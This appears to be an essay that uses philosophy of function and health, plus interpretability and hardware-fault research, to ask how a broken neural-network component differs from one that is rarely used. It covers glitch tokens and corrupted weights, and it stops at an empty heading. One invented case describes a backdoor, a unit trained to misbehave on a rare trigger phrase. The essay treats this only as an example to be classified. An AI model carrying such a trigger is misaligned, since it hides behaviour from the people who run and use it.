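# Distinguishing malfunction from rare use in neural network components

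## Components, functions and the cases to be told apart

A component of a neural network malfunctions when it cannot do what it is supposed to do in the circumstances that call for it. A component is in rare use when it is intact but seldom has occasion to act. The two conditions can look the same in a record of activity, because in either case the component may stay at zero almost all the time or occasionally respond to something for no obvious reason. An engineer who finds such a component has to decide whether to repair it, remove it or leave it alone. Philosophers meet the same problem in functionalism, the view that causal roles among inputs, outputs and other states define mental states, because the theory has to explain what happens to a role when the part that played it breaks.

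Normal operation can be defined by statistics alone, as whatever is frequent or likely. Other accounts appeal to what a part is for. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory draws on both, defining health as the readiness of each part to make its species-typical contribution to survival and reproduction.

### Units, weights, heads and features

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

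The simplest working part is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed curve. A common curve, ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has two weights, 2 and −1, and a bias of −3. Inputs of 4 and 1 give an activation of 4. Inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of −2, which becomes an activation of zero. The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, instead uses a smooth curve whose output is almost never exactly zero. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold above which a unit counts as active, and any figure for how often it is active depends on that choice.

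Most language models are transformers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a block of units, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running sum that feeds the layers above. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to one, and brings in information from them in those proportions. Because the shares always add up to one, a head is never simply off, as a ReLU unit can be. Calling a head inactive therefore requires a definition, such as that its output is very small.

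The fourth kind of component, the feature, came out of a disappointment with units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It is hard to say what a part like that is for. They looked instead for directions in activation space, meaning patterns that spread across many units at once, and wrote the activations of a whole layer as a sum:

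x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of all the units' activations on one token, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. A second, smaller network, trained to rebuild the activations from only a few features at a time, broke a layer of 512 units into 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script, and no single unit in the layer performs the same function.

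Researchers still disagree about whether features are the right parts to talk about. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and they report that attention heads mix unrelated roles much as units do. Arora and colleagues think units have been underrated. In their experiments, about a hundred units were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, and descriptions in terms of units were as compact as those in terms of features. "Component" here means any unit, weight, head or feature, without assuming which is the right part to talk about.

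### How training sets the weights

Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them. The network processes a batch of text, and a formula scores its predictions. The score, called the loss, is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that in fact came next. The procedure then works backwards through the network and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This quantity is the weight's gradient. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

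new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Then the next batch comes, and the process repeats a great many times.

When a ReLU unit is inactive on a token, the gradient for its own weights is zero, so that token does not change them (setting aside effects such as weight decay, which shrinks all weights). If a unit responds only to a rare script, then only the few passages that activate it can train it further.

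People design the training procedure and choose the data, but they do not design the mechanisms that result. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people almost never understand these mechanisms either. There is no design specification in which an engineer could look up what a given unit should do.

### What a part does, can do and is supposed to do

A trained network is a file of numbers, which the company that runs it copies to many machines. The three-hundredth unit of the twelfth layer is a type of part, and the copy of that unit running on a particular machine is an instance of the type. (Philosophers call an instance a "token", but here that word always means a piece of text.) A type can also span more than one file. Bricken and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting point and found a feature for Arabic script in each. The activity of the two features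 had a correlation of 0.91 over some 41 million tokens. It seems natural to call them two instances of one type, although neither file contains anything that identifies them as such.

What a part does, what it can do and what it is supposed to do are three different things. A fire extinguisher that has hung unused on a wall for twenty years may still be able to put out a fire. If it has lost its pressure, it can't put out a fire, but it is still supposed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man called Joe, whose pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is unable to secrete any. If a part lost its function whenever it lost the ability to perform it, malfunction would be impossible.

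Some things aren't supposed to do anything, so they can't malfunction. *Organizational accounts of malfunction* observes that a planet does nothing wrong when its orbit becomes unstable, and the same is true of a snow crystal that melts. A heart can malfunction, but only some of its effects are functions. It pumps blood and makes a throbbing noise, both reliably and at every beat in nearly everyone, so frequency can't distinguish the function from the side effect. A heart would be no worse as a heart if it pumped in silence, but its owner would die if it stopped moving blood, however loudly it throbbed.

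In *Function and Teleology*, Garson sets out two kinds of explanation for why pumping is the heart's function and the noise it makes is a by-product. On the first, pumping is the function because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts having pumped. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function. On the second, pumping is the function because of what it contributes to the body now.

The Arabic-script feature has a by-product too. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature (switched it off), the network got worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop. So the active feature makes some punctuation less likely than it should be. Suppressing full stops is presumably not the feature's function, if it has one.

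The definition of malfunction needs its clause about circumstances because a camera that takes a black picture in a dark room is in good order. The rest of the definition is also easy to apply to cameras since, as Garson says, a malfunctioning camera is one that cannot do what its manufacturer made it to do. A network is an awkward case between the camera and the heart. It has a manufacturer, but the manufacturer did not intend a particular function for the three-hundredth unit of the twelfth layer.

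### Where something can go wrong

Three levels need separating: the machinery that runs the network, the stored weights, and what the network learned.

The machinery consists of chips and the software that drives them. A defect in a chip can flip a bit, one of the binary digits that encode a number, and the damage depends heavily on which bit flips. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flip that turns 3.141 into 3248. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits one position at a time in a small model. Only flips in the bits that set a number's order of magnitude measurably affected the model's predictions.

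*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, summarises the terms engineers use for this chain of events. A fault is the physical event, and it becomes an error once it reaches the software. The error may then have no effect, cause a visible failure such as a crash, or lead to silent data corruption, in which the program continues with a wrong value and raises no alarm. Silent corruption is uncommon on any one chip but occurs regularly when thousands are in use. Google encountered it every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta counted six incidents in 54 days.

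A software fault outside a neural network can also look like a damaged component inside it. In August 2025, some users who asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, a question in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the characters to a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers, which Anthropic fixed by undoing the change. The company attributed that summer's complaints solely to infrastructure bugs. At first, it had been hard to distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback.

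Corruption is an unintended change to stored values or computation. In the stored weights, it means that a number in the file differs from the one that sound training would have left there. A hardware fault may or may not cause such a change. As Tyagi and colleagues explain, an error in an activation lasts for one calculation and then disappears, whereas an error in the gradient of a weight goes into the weight and stays. Altenbernd and colleagues compared training runs with deliberate faults against identical runs without them. In the main comparison, every faulty run ended with different weights, but many predicted text about as well as their fault-free counterparts. The fault rates were far higher than real ones, so the result is a stress test. It does show that corruption does not always cause harm, so it takes further argument to establish that a corrupted component malfunctions.

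Lastly, the chips and the file can both be free of faults while the network has learned something its makers did not want. Sharkey and colleagues cite an image model that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Every part of that model may have been doing what training shaped it to do, and it is far from obvious that any single component is to blame.

(Readers who know the psychologist David Marr's three levels, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply to neural networks, should keep them apart from these. Marr's levels are three descriptions of one working machine: a cash register adds, it adds by carrying digits, and it carries digits by means of gears or circuits.)

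### Four cases

Four invented examples put the difficulty in a form that any account of malfunction can be tried on.

The rare unit belongs to a language model and responds to a script that accounts for 1 in 10,000 tokens. It is active on those tokens, where it makes further characters of the script more likely, and its activation is zero on all others. It has never been damaged. The unit is a simplified version of a real feature, the Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer network, which is spread over many units and responds less selectively. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, rising to 98% where it was strongly active and falling to 25% where it was barely active.

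The scrambled unit is the same unit with corrupted weights. It is still active on 1 in 10,000 tokens, but these are now a random selection. It may activate on a comma in a recipe and stay at zero through a whole page of the script.

The shared fault is a corrupted weight in the master file from which the company makes all its copies of the network, so every copy has it. Such a weight could enter the file unnoticed. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes how a corrupted value can pass through activations and gradients into the weights while the loss looks normal, and notes that some of these errors fade as training continues while others leave lasting damage.

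A planted trigger is a unit that responds to one rare phrase because someone deliberately trained the network to misbehave on it. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Gradient descent shaped the unit in the same way as any other, using examples that paired the phrase with the bad behaviour. The unit did not result from a flipped bit or a corrupted file.

Each case is hard to classify for a different reason. The rare unit and the scrambled unit have identical activity counts, so an engineer who knows only how often each is active can't tell them apart. Every copy has the shared fault, so comparing copies doesn't reveal it. The planted trigger works exactly as someone intended, but the people who run and use the network would want it removed. An account of malfunction might be based on how often a part is active, what it responds to, the state of other copies, the history that shaped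 it, or somebody's intentions. Which of these facts make one of the four cases a malfunction and another merely rare use?

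## Normal operation defined by frequency

A purely statistical account of normal operation would be the easiest to apply, because it would not require finding out what a part is for, how it arose or who wanted it. This makes it attractive for trained networks, which come without a specification of their parts.

Functionalists have their own reason to want such an account. A functionalist theory of mind largely describes transitions, in which a system in one internal state receives an input, enters another state and produces an output. Injured people fail to make many of these transitions and still have minds. Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, mention locked-in syndrome, in which injury prevents nearly all behaviour. They argue that no theory could list the effects of every possible injury, so a functionalist has to describe how mental states are normally connected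 and then explain what "normally" means. A functionalist who does not appeal to purpose can explain it only in terms of probability.

They consider and reject three forms of the idea. The question is whether it is normal for a system in state S to enter state S′ when it receives input I. P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B.

- The individual form: P(this system enters S′ | it is in S and receives I) is high.
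- The type form: P(a system of this type enters S′ | it is in S and receives I) is more than one half.
- The environment form: P(a system of this type enters S′ | it is in S, receives I and is in a normal environment) is high.

For a unit in a network, I is a token and S′ is the unit's being active.

### What this system is likely to do

Suppose, a little more realistically than before, that the rare unit misses some tokens of its script and occasionally responds to something else. It is active on 95% of rare-script tokens and on 1 in 100,000 others. The script still makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens. The unit's marginal frequency, meaning how often it is active over all inputs taken together, is then

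P(active) = (0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.9999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.000105

or about 1.05 in 10,000. The scrambled unit is active at that same rate on every kind of input. In a million tokens, an engineer could expect roughly these numbers of activations:

| | Rare unit | Scrambled unit |
|---|---|---|
| On the 100 rare-script tokens | 95 | 0.01 |
| On the 999,900 other tokens | 10 | 105 |
| Total | 105 | 105 |

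Counting for longer doesn't separate the two units' totals. Over a million tokens, chance alone would typically move either total by about ten. Over a billion, the engineer would know both rates far more precisely and would find them the same. Removing every unit whose rate falls below some threshold would therefore remove both units or neither.

The individual form requires more than a total because it is conditional on the input, but it still misclassifies the scrambled unit. Given a token of the rare script, this unit stays at zero about 99.99% of the time. Staying at zero is therefore what it is likely to do, which the individual form counts as normal operation. Koons and Pruss raise this as their first objection. A badly injured subsystem may rarely or never do what it should, and it can still be, for example, the subsystem that processes visual shapes.

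Comparing the unit with its own past isn't enough to identify a malfunction. Its responses changed when its weights did, but training also changes how a unit responds. Before training, the rare unit had random weights and didn't respond to its script, so if every change in response were a malfunction, learning to respond to the script would have been one. Someone has to choose which period is the standard, because the frequencies from each period don't determine that choice.

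A second objection adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A manipulator wants a woman's thoughts to follow a certain course and is ready to step in if she shows signs of leaving it. She follows it of her own accord, so he never acts. Koons and Pruss think it obvious that a manipulator who never acts can't deprive her of her mental states. Yet his presence changes the probabilities, because she would now reach the planned state no matter which state she had been in before. Defining the system to exclude him doesn't help, they argue, because an odd disorder in one part of her own brain could play the same role. Similarly, an engineer could write software that watches the scrambled unit and is ready to switch it on whenever the script appears. The probability that the unit is active on the script would jump to nearly one before the software had ever acted, with no change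 in the unit.

The example is contrived, and a statistician could avoid it by using recorded frequencies instead of probabilities, since an intervener who never acts does not affect the record. But this creates a problem for rarely used components. If the script has not come up since the engineer began recording, the unit has no recorded frequency for it.

### What most systems of its type do

The type form classifies a scrambled unit as abnormal as long as only a few copies of the network are damaged. If the unit responds to the script in 999 copies and does not respond in one, the unit in that one copy is abnormal, even if it behaves consistently.

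Koons and Pruss object that this is circular. The functionalist wants to define a system's type by its functions, and so can't define those functions by reference to other systems of the same type. A logician might try to define the types and functions together, in a single statement that there exist types whose members are related in certain ways. But a mind that was the only one of its kind would still be a problem, because most members of a one-member type do whatever that member does, and the definition reduces to the individual form.

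The circularity is easier to avoid for a part than for a whole mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes a solution that works for organs. Doctors can recognise a heart by its position and connections, so they can call one abnormal at an autopsy, when it no longer does anything. Position also identifies units across copies of one network file, since the three-hundredth unit of the twelfth layer is still in that position when it breaks. Separately trained networks have no shared positions. Bricken and colleagues found the counterpart of their Arabic-script feature in a second network by looking for similar activity. If the counterpart had been scrambled, they would have found no match, and it would have been excluded from the type instead of counted as a broken member of it.

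The environment form takes into account that a system's behaviour depends on its surroundings. In a service where the script makes up 1 in 100 tokens, the same intact rare unit would be active on about 95 in 10,000 tokens. On text without any of the script, the rate would fall to 1 in 100,000. The environment form therefore requires a choice of which mixture of text is normal. Koons and Pruss doubt that anyone can specify a normal environment without bringing in something like purpose. An engineer might choose the training text because the unit acquired its response there. That is a sensible choice, but it relies on the unit's history rather than on frequency. If the engineer instead chose whatever mixture most users send, the normal mixture could change whenever the company found new customers.

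Philosophers of medicine have run into the same difficulty. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, judges organs by how they perform in "benchmark" environments. The organ's performance must matter in these environments, which rules out total darkness for eyes. They must also be common environments in which the species has sustained its population, which rules out places with no vitamin C. Both conditions are reasonable, but they go beyond frequency, since one concerns what the organ contributes and the other whether the species can live there. Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, objects that appealing to normal environments only moves the problem to the choice of environment, which may be even more contested.

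### Boorse's definitions

Hausman was defending a version of the biostatistical theory, whose name makes it sound like a purely statistical account. It isn't one. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, begins by denying that being statistically normal is either necessary or sufficient for health. Red hair is unusual and perfectly healthy, while minor lung inflammation is nearly universal and is a disease. His own proposal has four parts:

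- The reference class, against which a doctor judges an individual, is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". In practice it is an age group of one sex of a species.
- A normal function of a part or process, within members of that class, is a "statistically typical contribution by it to their individual survival and reproduction".
- Health is normal functional ability. Each internal part is ready to perform all of its normal functions "on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency".
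- A disease is "a type of internal state which impairs health", which means that it "reduces one or more functional abilities below typical efficiency".

(Schwartz, whose criticisms come below, pointed out that most men of 70 have finished reproducing, so that "survival and reproduction" might leave their hearts without a function. He suggested "or" in place of "and". Boorse's 2014 restatement, which *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* reproduces, has "or".)

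The definitions use frequency in two ways. First, it separates standard contributions from flukes. If a squirrel escapes a car because its tail catches in a crack, defence against cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails. Second, it sets the level of performance that counts as adequate, so people don't have night blindness just because they see less well in the dark than cats. Frequency does not determine the goal, which is needed to rule out a heart's noise as one of its functions.

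The goal also determines which direction of deviation from the average is worse. A long-distance runner's heart may be as far from the average as a failing one, but Boorse counts it as healthy because it serves the goal better. Sometimes the worse direction is hard to identify. Hausman gives the example of Jack, whose thyroid is overactive, and Jill, whose thyroid is underactive. A table of hormone levels shows that both are unusual, but not whose thyroid is working less efficiently, because that depends on what the hormones do for the rest of the body. Physiologists have to rank levels of efficiency before they can count how many people are at each one.

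Boorse first defined normal functioning by what parts do, then changed this to their "readiness", or what they are able to do, because a haemophiliac who never gets injured is still ill. The definition therefore covers functions that are rarely used. His "typical occasions" are those on which members of the class typically perform the function, and they needn't be frequent, since blood clots after a wound and wounds are infrequent.

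To apply this account to a network, an engineer has to replace survival and reproduction with another goal, and the obvious candidate is accurate prediction of the next token. By that standard, the rare unit is healthy because it can improve predictions whenever its script appears. The scrambled unit can't do this, although it is active just as often. These verdicts are right, but they depend on a goal that activity counts can't provide, and someone else might choose a different one. The person who planted the trigger in the network wanted it to misbehave on a particular phrase, and the trigger unit reliably contributes to that goal.

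### Common diseases and the shared fault

Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, tests what he calls the frequency approach to defining dysfunction once the goal is set. On this approach, the distribution of performance within the reference class determines roughly where dysfunction begins. If performance follows a bell curve, for instance, the line might have to fall near two standard deviations below the mean, with only about 2% of the class below it.

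Many diseases are far more common than that. Schwartz cites an estimate that more than 30% of dogs in some breeds have hip dysplasia, a serious dysfunction of the hip joint. Benign enlargement of the prostate causes serious urinary trouble in more than 17% of men over 70 on one of the strictest definitions, and in as many as 28% on looser ones. If hip function followed a bell curve, the line between normal function and dysfunction would have to sit only about half a standard deviation below the mean to include 30% of the dogs. For the 17% prostate figure, it would have to sit about one standard deviation below the mean, so no single cutoff fits both.

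Defining dysfunction by frequency can also label healthy parts as dysfunctional. Schwartz imagines a population of 20-year-old men whose hearts all pump strongly. On the frequency approach, the men in the bottom 2% of the bell curve still have dysfunctional hearts. The network equivalent would be a rule that the least active 2% of features are damaged. Under that rule, about 82 of the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues extracted would count as damaged, whether or not they worked properly.

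These cases count against using rarity to separate malfunction from normal operation. They don't refute the bare type form, which goes by what most members of the class do, because 70% of the dogs still have sound hips. A disease is a counterexample to that majority test only if it affects more than half the class. Boorse himself lists candidates, including tooth decay and the thickening of arteries with age, and offers two repairs. First, he requires every part to work normally at its own location, so tooth decay counts as a disease unless some particular spot is decayed in most people. Second, he extends the definition of disease to cover any limitation on functional ability caused by environmental agents, such as polluted air. Schwartz replies that the environmental clause doesn't help with enlarged prostates or dysplastic hips, which have no clear environmental cause. Boorse accepts that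 his revised definition rules out a universal genetic disease.

Schwartz says he knows of no universal disease, which is one reason he concentrates on common ones. Universal faults are routine in networks, because copying a network's file also copies its faults. Under the type form, a shared fault is therefore normal, and if an engineer repaired the faulty weight in a single copy, that copy would be abnormal.

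Boorse's environmental clause might help here if the corruption came from outside, such as from a defective chip. But the clause covers only conditions with environmental causes, so it would not cover a universal fault produced by training, just as it would not cover a universal genetic disease.

### How bad is bad enough?

Schwartz's main example is Mr Smith, aged 70. The average heart pushes out about 60% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, a figure that doctors call the ejection fraction. After a heart attack, Mr Smith's ejection fraction settles around 50%, which is below average but within the normal range. Some years later it drops to 20%. Fluid leaks into his lungs, he is short of breath, and his doctors diagnose heart failure. His heart became dysfunctional somewhere between 50% and 20%, and Schwartz calls the problem of what determines that point the line-drawing problem.

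Boorse holds that the line between normal function and dysfunction "can only be conventionally chosen" and that its exact place seldom matters, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. But some choices would be clearly wrong, such as a line that classed a child taller than 60% of other children as having dwarfism. And if the line depends on rarity, a patient's diagnosis depends on how many other people have the same condition. If an ejection fraction of 20% became common among men of 70, it would no longer count as a dysfunction, even though the men who had it would be just as breathless.

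Schwartz therefore defines dysfunction by consequences as well as frequency. The worse the effects of a given level of performance, the larger the share of the population that may count as dysfunctional. He imagines two areas of the brain, both involved in coordinating movement, that lose cells with age. Among men of 70, the distributions for the two areas have the same shape, but the lowest 30% for one area show symptoms of moderate Parkinson's disease, compared with only the lowest 2% for the other. It seems right to call the lowest 30% dysfunctional in the first case and only the lowest 2% in the second, and Schwartz thinks doctors would agree.

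Much then depends on what counts as a bad consequence. It can't be reduced survival or reproduction alone, because a blind person in a supportive society may lose neither. It can't be anything the person minds, or a man who was vain about his ejection fraction could make himself ill by wanting a higher one. Schwartz settles on effects that significantly diminish an activity that has long been standard in the species, and he allows the activity to be that of a single part. This lets him say that a few liver cells are dysfunctional when they have lost a standard ability, even if the liver as a whole is fine. But the appeal to consequences has now changed character. In the liver example, the bad consequence of the cells' condition is simply that they can't do what liver cells have done for thousands of years, so the standard comes from the species' past. (Schwartz doesn't think that natural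 selection could draw the line by itself, and he concedes that his own proposal leaves some arbitrariness.)

Hausman thinks Schwartz is right about the diseases but has misread Boorse. On his reading, statistics identify only the median level of performance, which serves as the standard of adequacy. A part is pathological if it performs much worse than the median, however many others do too. By this standard, 30% of a dog breed can have pathological hips, and the healthy young men count as healthy because none of them is much worse than the median. Hausman says the median is a good standard because natural selection more or less guarantees that it is adequate as long as the environment is stable. This is a fair defence for hearts and hips, but it does not help with the shared fault, where the median copy is corrupted and no process has removed the bad files.

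Another proposal, from Schramme, doesn't use the median. He argues that statistics are evidence of where the line falls but don't determine it. A heart has to pump enough blood for the other organs to work, about 5 litres a minute in an adult at rest, and a heart that can't do this is dysfunctional even if most hearts can't. He admits that someone has to decide which performance to take as the baseline, since a runner needs more blood than a sleeper. Once that is decided, he thinks, the required level is a matter of fact.

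The rare unit could decline gradually, as Mr Smith's heart did. It might respond to 95% of its script's tokens, then 80%, then 20%. Following Schramme, an engineer would ask how reliably the unit must respond for the later layers to predict the script well. The answer would apply to every copy of the network, no matter how many had declined in the same way.

### Choosing the comparison group

Any version of the theory that judges a part by comparing it with others must specify a comparison group. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that the choice of group determines whether a part counts as healthy, and that Boorse has no empirical reason for his choice. A heavy drinker's liver is diseased when compared with those of other people of the same age and sex, but it may be typical, and therefore healthy, when compared with those of other heavy drinkers. Heavy drinkers are the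 wrong group, but if the reason is that many of them have diseased livers, Boorse needs to know which livers are diseased before he can apply his definition of disease.

She finds that none of the words in Boorse's description of a reference class excludes groups of people who share a disease. Such groups occur in nature, so "natural" doesn't exclude them. Nor does "uniform", since people with the same genetic syndrome can resemble one another closely. "Design" includes Huntington's disease if it means what is in the genes, and sickle-cell anaemia if it means what natural selection maintains.

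Her most pointed example is a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that its reference classes also take account of sexual orientation. Homosexuality counts as a disease on Boorse's theory because it interferes with reproduction relative to all men of the same age. Boorse accepted this but denied that it made homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. The rival theory does not classify it as a disease, because it is typical of its reference class. Kingma argues that no empirical fact shows which theory is correct, and that choosing between them is a value judgment.

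Boorse answered in 2014 with an analogy. We can tell without consulting our values that a mare is correctly defined as an adult female horse, not as an adult female mammal. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, sides with Boorse but finds the analogy weak, partly because "mare" just means an adult female horse, whereas knowing what "disease" means isn't enough to settle what is a disease.

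Werkhoven's own reply to the charge of circularity is better. He says Kingma has confused what a definition means with what justifies it. A person can understand "statistically normal within a reference class" without knowing which conditions are diseases. Philosophers can use clear cases to choose among definitions, just as they can test a theory of causation against obvious causes and effects. Werkhoven also denies that the clear cases must reflect values. Cowpox was a disease even when people were glad to have it because it protected them from smallpox. *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease* (2020) likewise argues that Boorse's choices need not be circular or driven by values. *Health as a Secondary Property* accepts that the choice of reference class has no objective justification but denies that disease is a matter of values.

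Whether values come in matters a great deal in medicine. The purely statistical account made a different promise, which was to need nothing except frequencies, and Werkhoven's defence doesn't restore it. If medical judgement about clear cases justifies the choice of reference class, then something other than a frequency has done the choosing. (In 2010 Kingma raised a related dilemma about the situations in which organs operate.)

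An engineer has at least as much freedom as a doctor in choosing a comparison group. A scrambled unit that is unusual among a thousand copies of the network may be typical among units with corrupted weights. A fault shared by all the copies now running is typical of them but not of versions of the file saved before the corruption. The earlier versions seem clearly better for comparison because they lack the fault, but an engineer who gives that reason has already decided which version is sound.

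## Frequency relative to the situation

A natural fix is to measure how often a component is active on a given kind of input instead of how often it is active overall. This distinguishes the rare unit, which is active on 95% of rare-script tokens, from the scrambled unit, which is active on about 0.01% of them.

### Waiting for the right token

An engineer needs very few tokens of the right kind. If an intact unit misses 5% of the script's tokens, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the probability that it misses two in a row is

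0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

The scrambled unit would almost certainly stay at zero both times, so two misses are about 400 times more probable from a scrambled unit than from an intact one. That is strong evidence about a single unit, but it means less to an engineer checking thousands. Suppose all 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues extracted were intact, and each missed 5% of the tokens it should respond to. About ten would miss two in a row by chance. Requiring three misses in a row would cut the expected number of false alarms from about ten to about 0.5.

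Finding the tokens is harder. The script makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens, so the probability that a random sample of n tokens contains none of it is

P(none) = (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a script makes up one in 10,000 tokens, a random sample of 10,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of containing none of it, and a sample of 30,000 still has about a 5% chance. An engineer can't use a sample without the script to measure how often a component is active when the script appears. Continuous text is more likely to miss the script because the script's tokens cluster in passages. If it always appeared in passages of 100 tokens, there would be only about one passage per million tokens, and a continuous stretch of 10,000 tokens would miss it about 99% of the time.

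The engineer could look for text in the script, but only after learning which script it is. The rare unit's record is enough to identify it, since about 95 of every 105 activations fall on that script. The scrambled unit's activations fall on tokens at random, so the engineer would need another source, such as an undamaged copy, to learn which tokens to try.

A low conditional frequency isn't a malfunction in itself, either. Most units in the network work properly and don't respond to the script. A statistician who wants to call the scrambled unit's inactivity a failure without mentioning purpose has to go back to comparing the unit with its counterparts in other copies. Kingma objects to this kind of comparison, which takes whatever is typical in a situation as the standard for that situation.

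### Kingma's dilemma

Kingma presented the problem in *Paracetamol, Poison, and Polio* (2010). In *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* (2021), Thorell retells it through Kingma's four cases about the digestive system of a woman called Carol.

| Carol's situation | Her digestive system | Typical for that situation? | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing after a meal | Working at full capacity | Yes | Healthy |
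| Fasting | Almost dormant | Yes | Healthy |
| Exercising | Almost dormant | Yes | Healthy |
| Relaxing after a meal, having swallowed a poison that paralyses digestion | Almost dormant | Yes | Diseased |

If a doctor compared Carol's digestion with its average activity over all situations, it would count as defective whenever she skipped lunch or went for a run. A statistical theory therefore has to compare it with what is typical in her situation, which gives the right verdict on fasting and exercise. But almost anyone's digestion would stop after that poison, so the poisoned digestive system would count as healthy by the same comparison. Liver failure is likewise typical after a large overdose of paracetamol, so a liver that failed after one would also count as healthy. Kingma concludes that a statistical theory can account for organs that rest when they should or for diseases that particular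 situations cause, but not for both.

A theory that excluded poisonings from the comparison because they are rare would also have to exclude the rare script, so it would not apply to the rare unit on the only tokens where that unit matters. Excluding poisonings because they are harmful would avoid this problem, but the theory would then need a standard of harm that doesn't come from frequencies.

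### Tokens on which every copy fails

There are also particular situations in which language models typically fail. Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the network stores a list of weights, called an embedding, which is the first layer's input whenever that token appears. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the network's training text. A model given one of these tokens may invent things or produce gibberish. Researchers call them glitch tokens, and the best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

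Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in 24 models. An input embedding gets no gradient from a batch of text that lacks its token, so without training it stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero through weight decay. For most models, they therefore ranked tokens by the size of their embeddings. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, they measured how close each embedding was to those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that would get a model to repeat an ordinary token, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%.

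Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 2,540 tokens tested were under-trained, and across models the total was usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check their method against it, and they found that the size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token had appeared in training. When they tested OLMo's whole vocabulary instead of only the 2% of tokens ranked most likely to be under-trained, the number of confirmed tokens rose only from 175 to 191, so the ranking had missed few.

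These failures raise the problem that Kingma describes for a statistical account. Every copy of a model has the same embeddings, so every copy fails on the same tokens, and failure is the typical response to them. Comparing the model with separately trained models doesn't reliably help. GPT-J and Phi-2 were developed independently, but both reused the tokenizer of the older GPT-2, and both fail on " SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo did not confirm the token as a problem in GPT-2 itself.

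Unlike a poisoned liver, an embedding that was never trained hasn't lost an ability, so someone could argue that it was never supposed to do anything. If a token is too rare in training, its embedding may never learn a useful response, whereas rare use doesn't harm a unit that has already learned its response.

Later researchers have used wider definitions. *GlitchMiner* (2024) argues that searches based on known patterns in the embeddings may miss tokens that fail for other reasons, so it looks for tokens that make a model's predictions very uncertain. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of glitch tokens in recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. By this standard, 17.17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary qualifies, compared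 with the 0.4% that Land and Bartolo confirmed in its predecessor. Most of the gap probably comes from the tests, since a model can miscount the letters in a word that it otherwise handles well.

Tang and colleagues also found that a model often handles a glitch token's text correctly when the text is split into different tokens. One model misidentified "fortawesome", a glitch token, as a game about building forts, but correctly described a library of icons when the word had a space in the middle. Their repair replaces each glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string. This fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models without changing the models, which suggests that the problem is usually in how the network handles one token, not a general inability to handle the text.

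A token that fails whenever it is used by itself can still be needed to build one that works. Tokenizers build long tokens by joining shorter ones, and Tang and colleagues tried to fix glitch tokens by deleting the rules that produce them. Without the rule for the glitch token "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build the ordinary token "Infrastructure". In the Llama model, the deletions fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, and the overall failure rate rose to 18.91%.

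### Appropriate situations and lasting abilities

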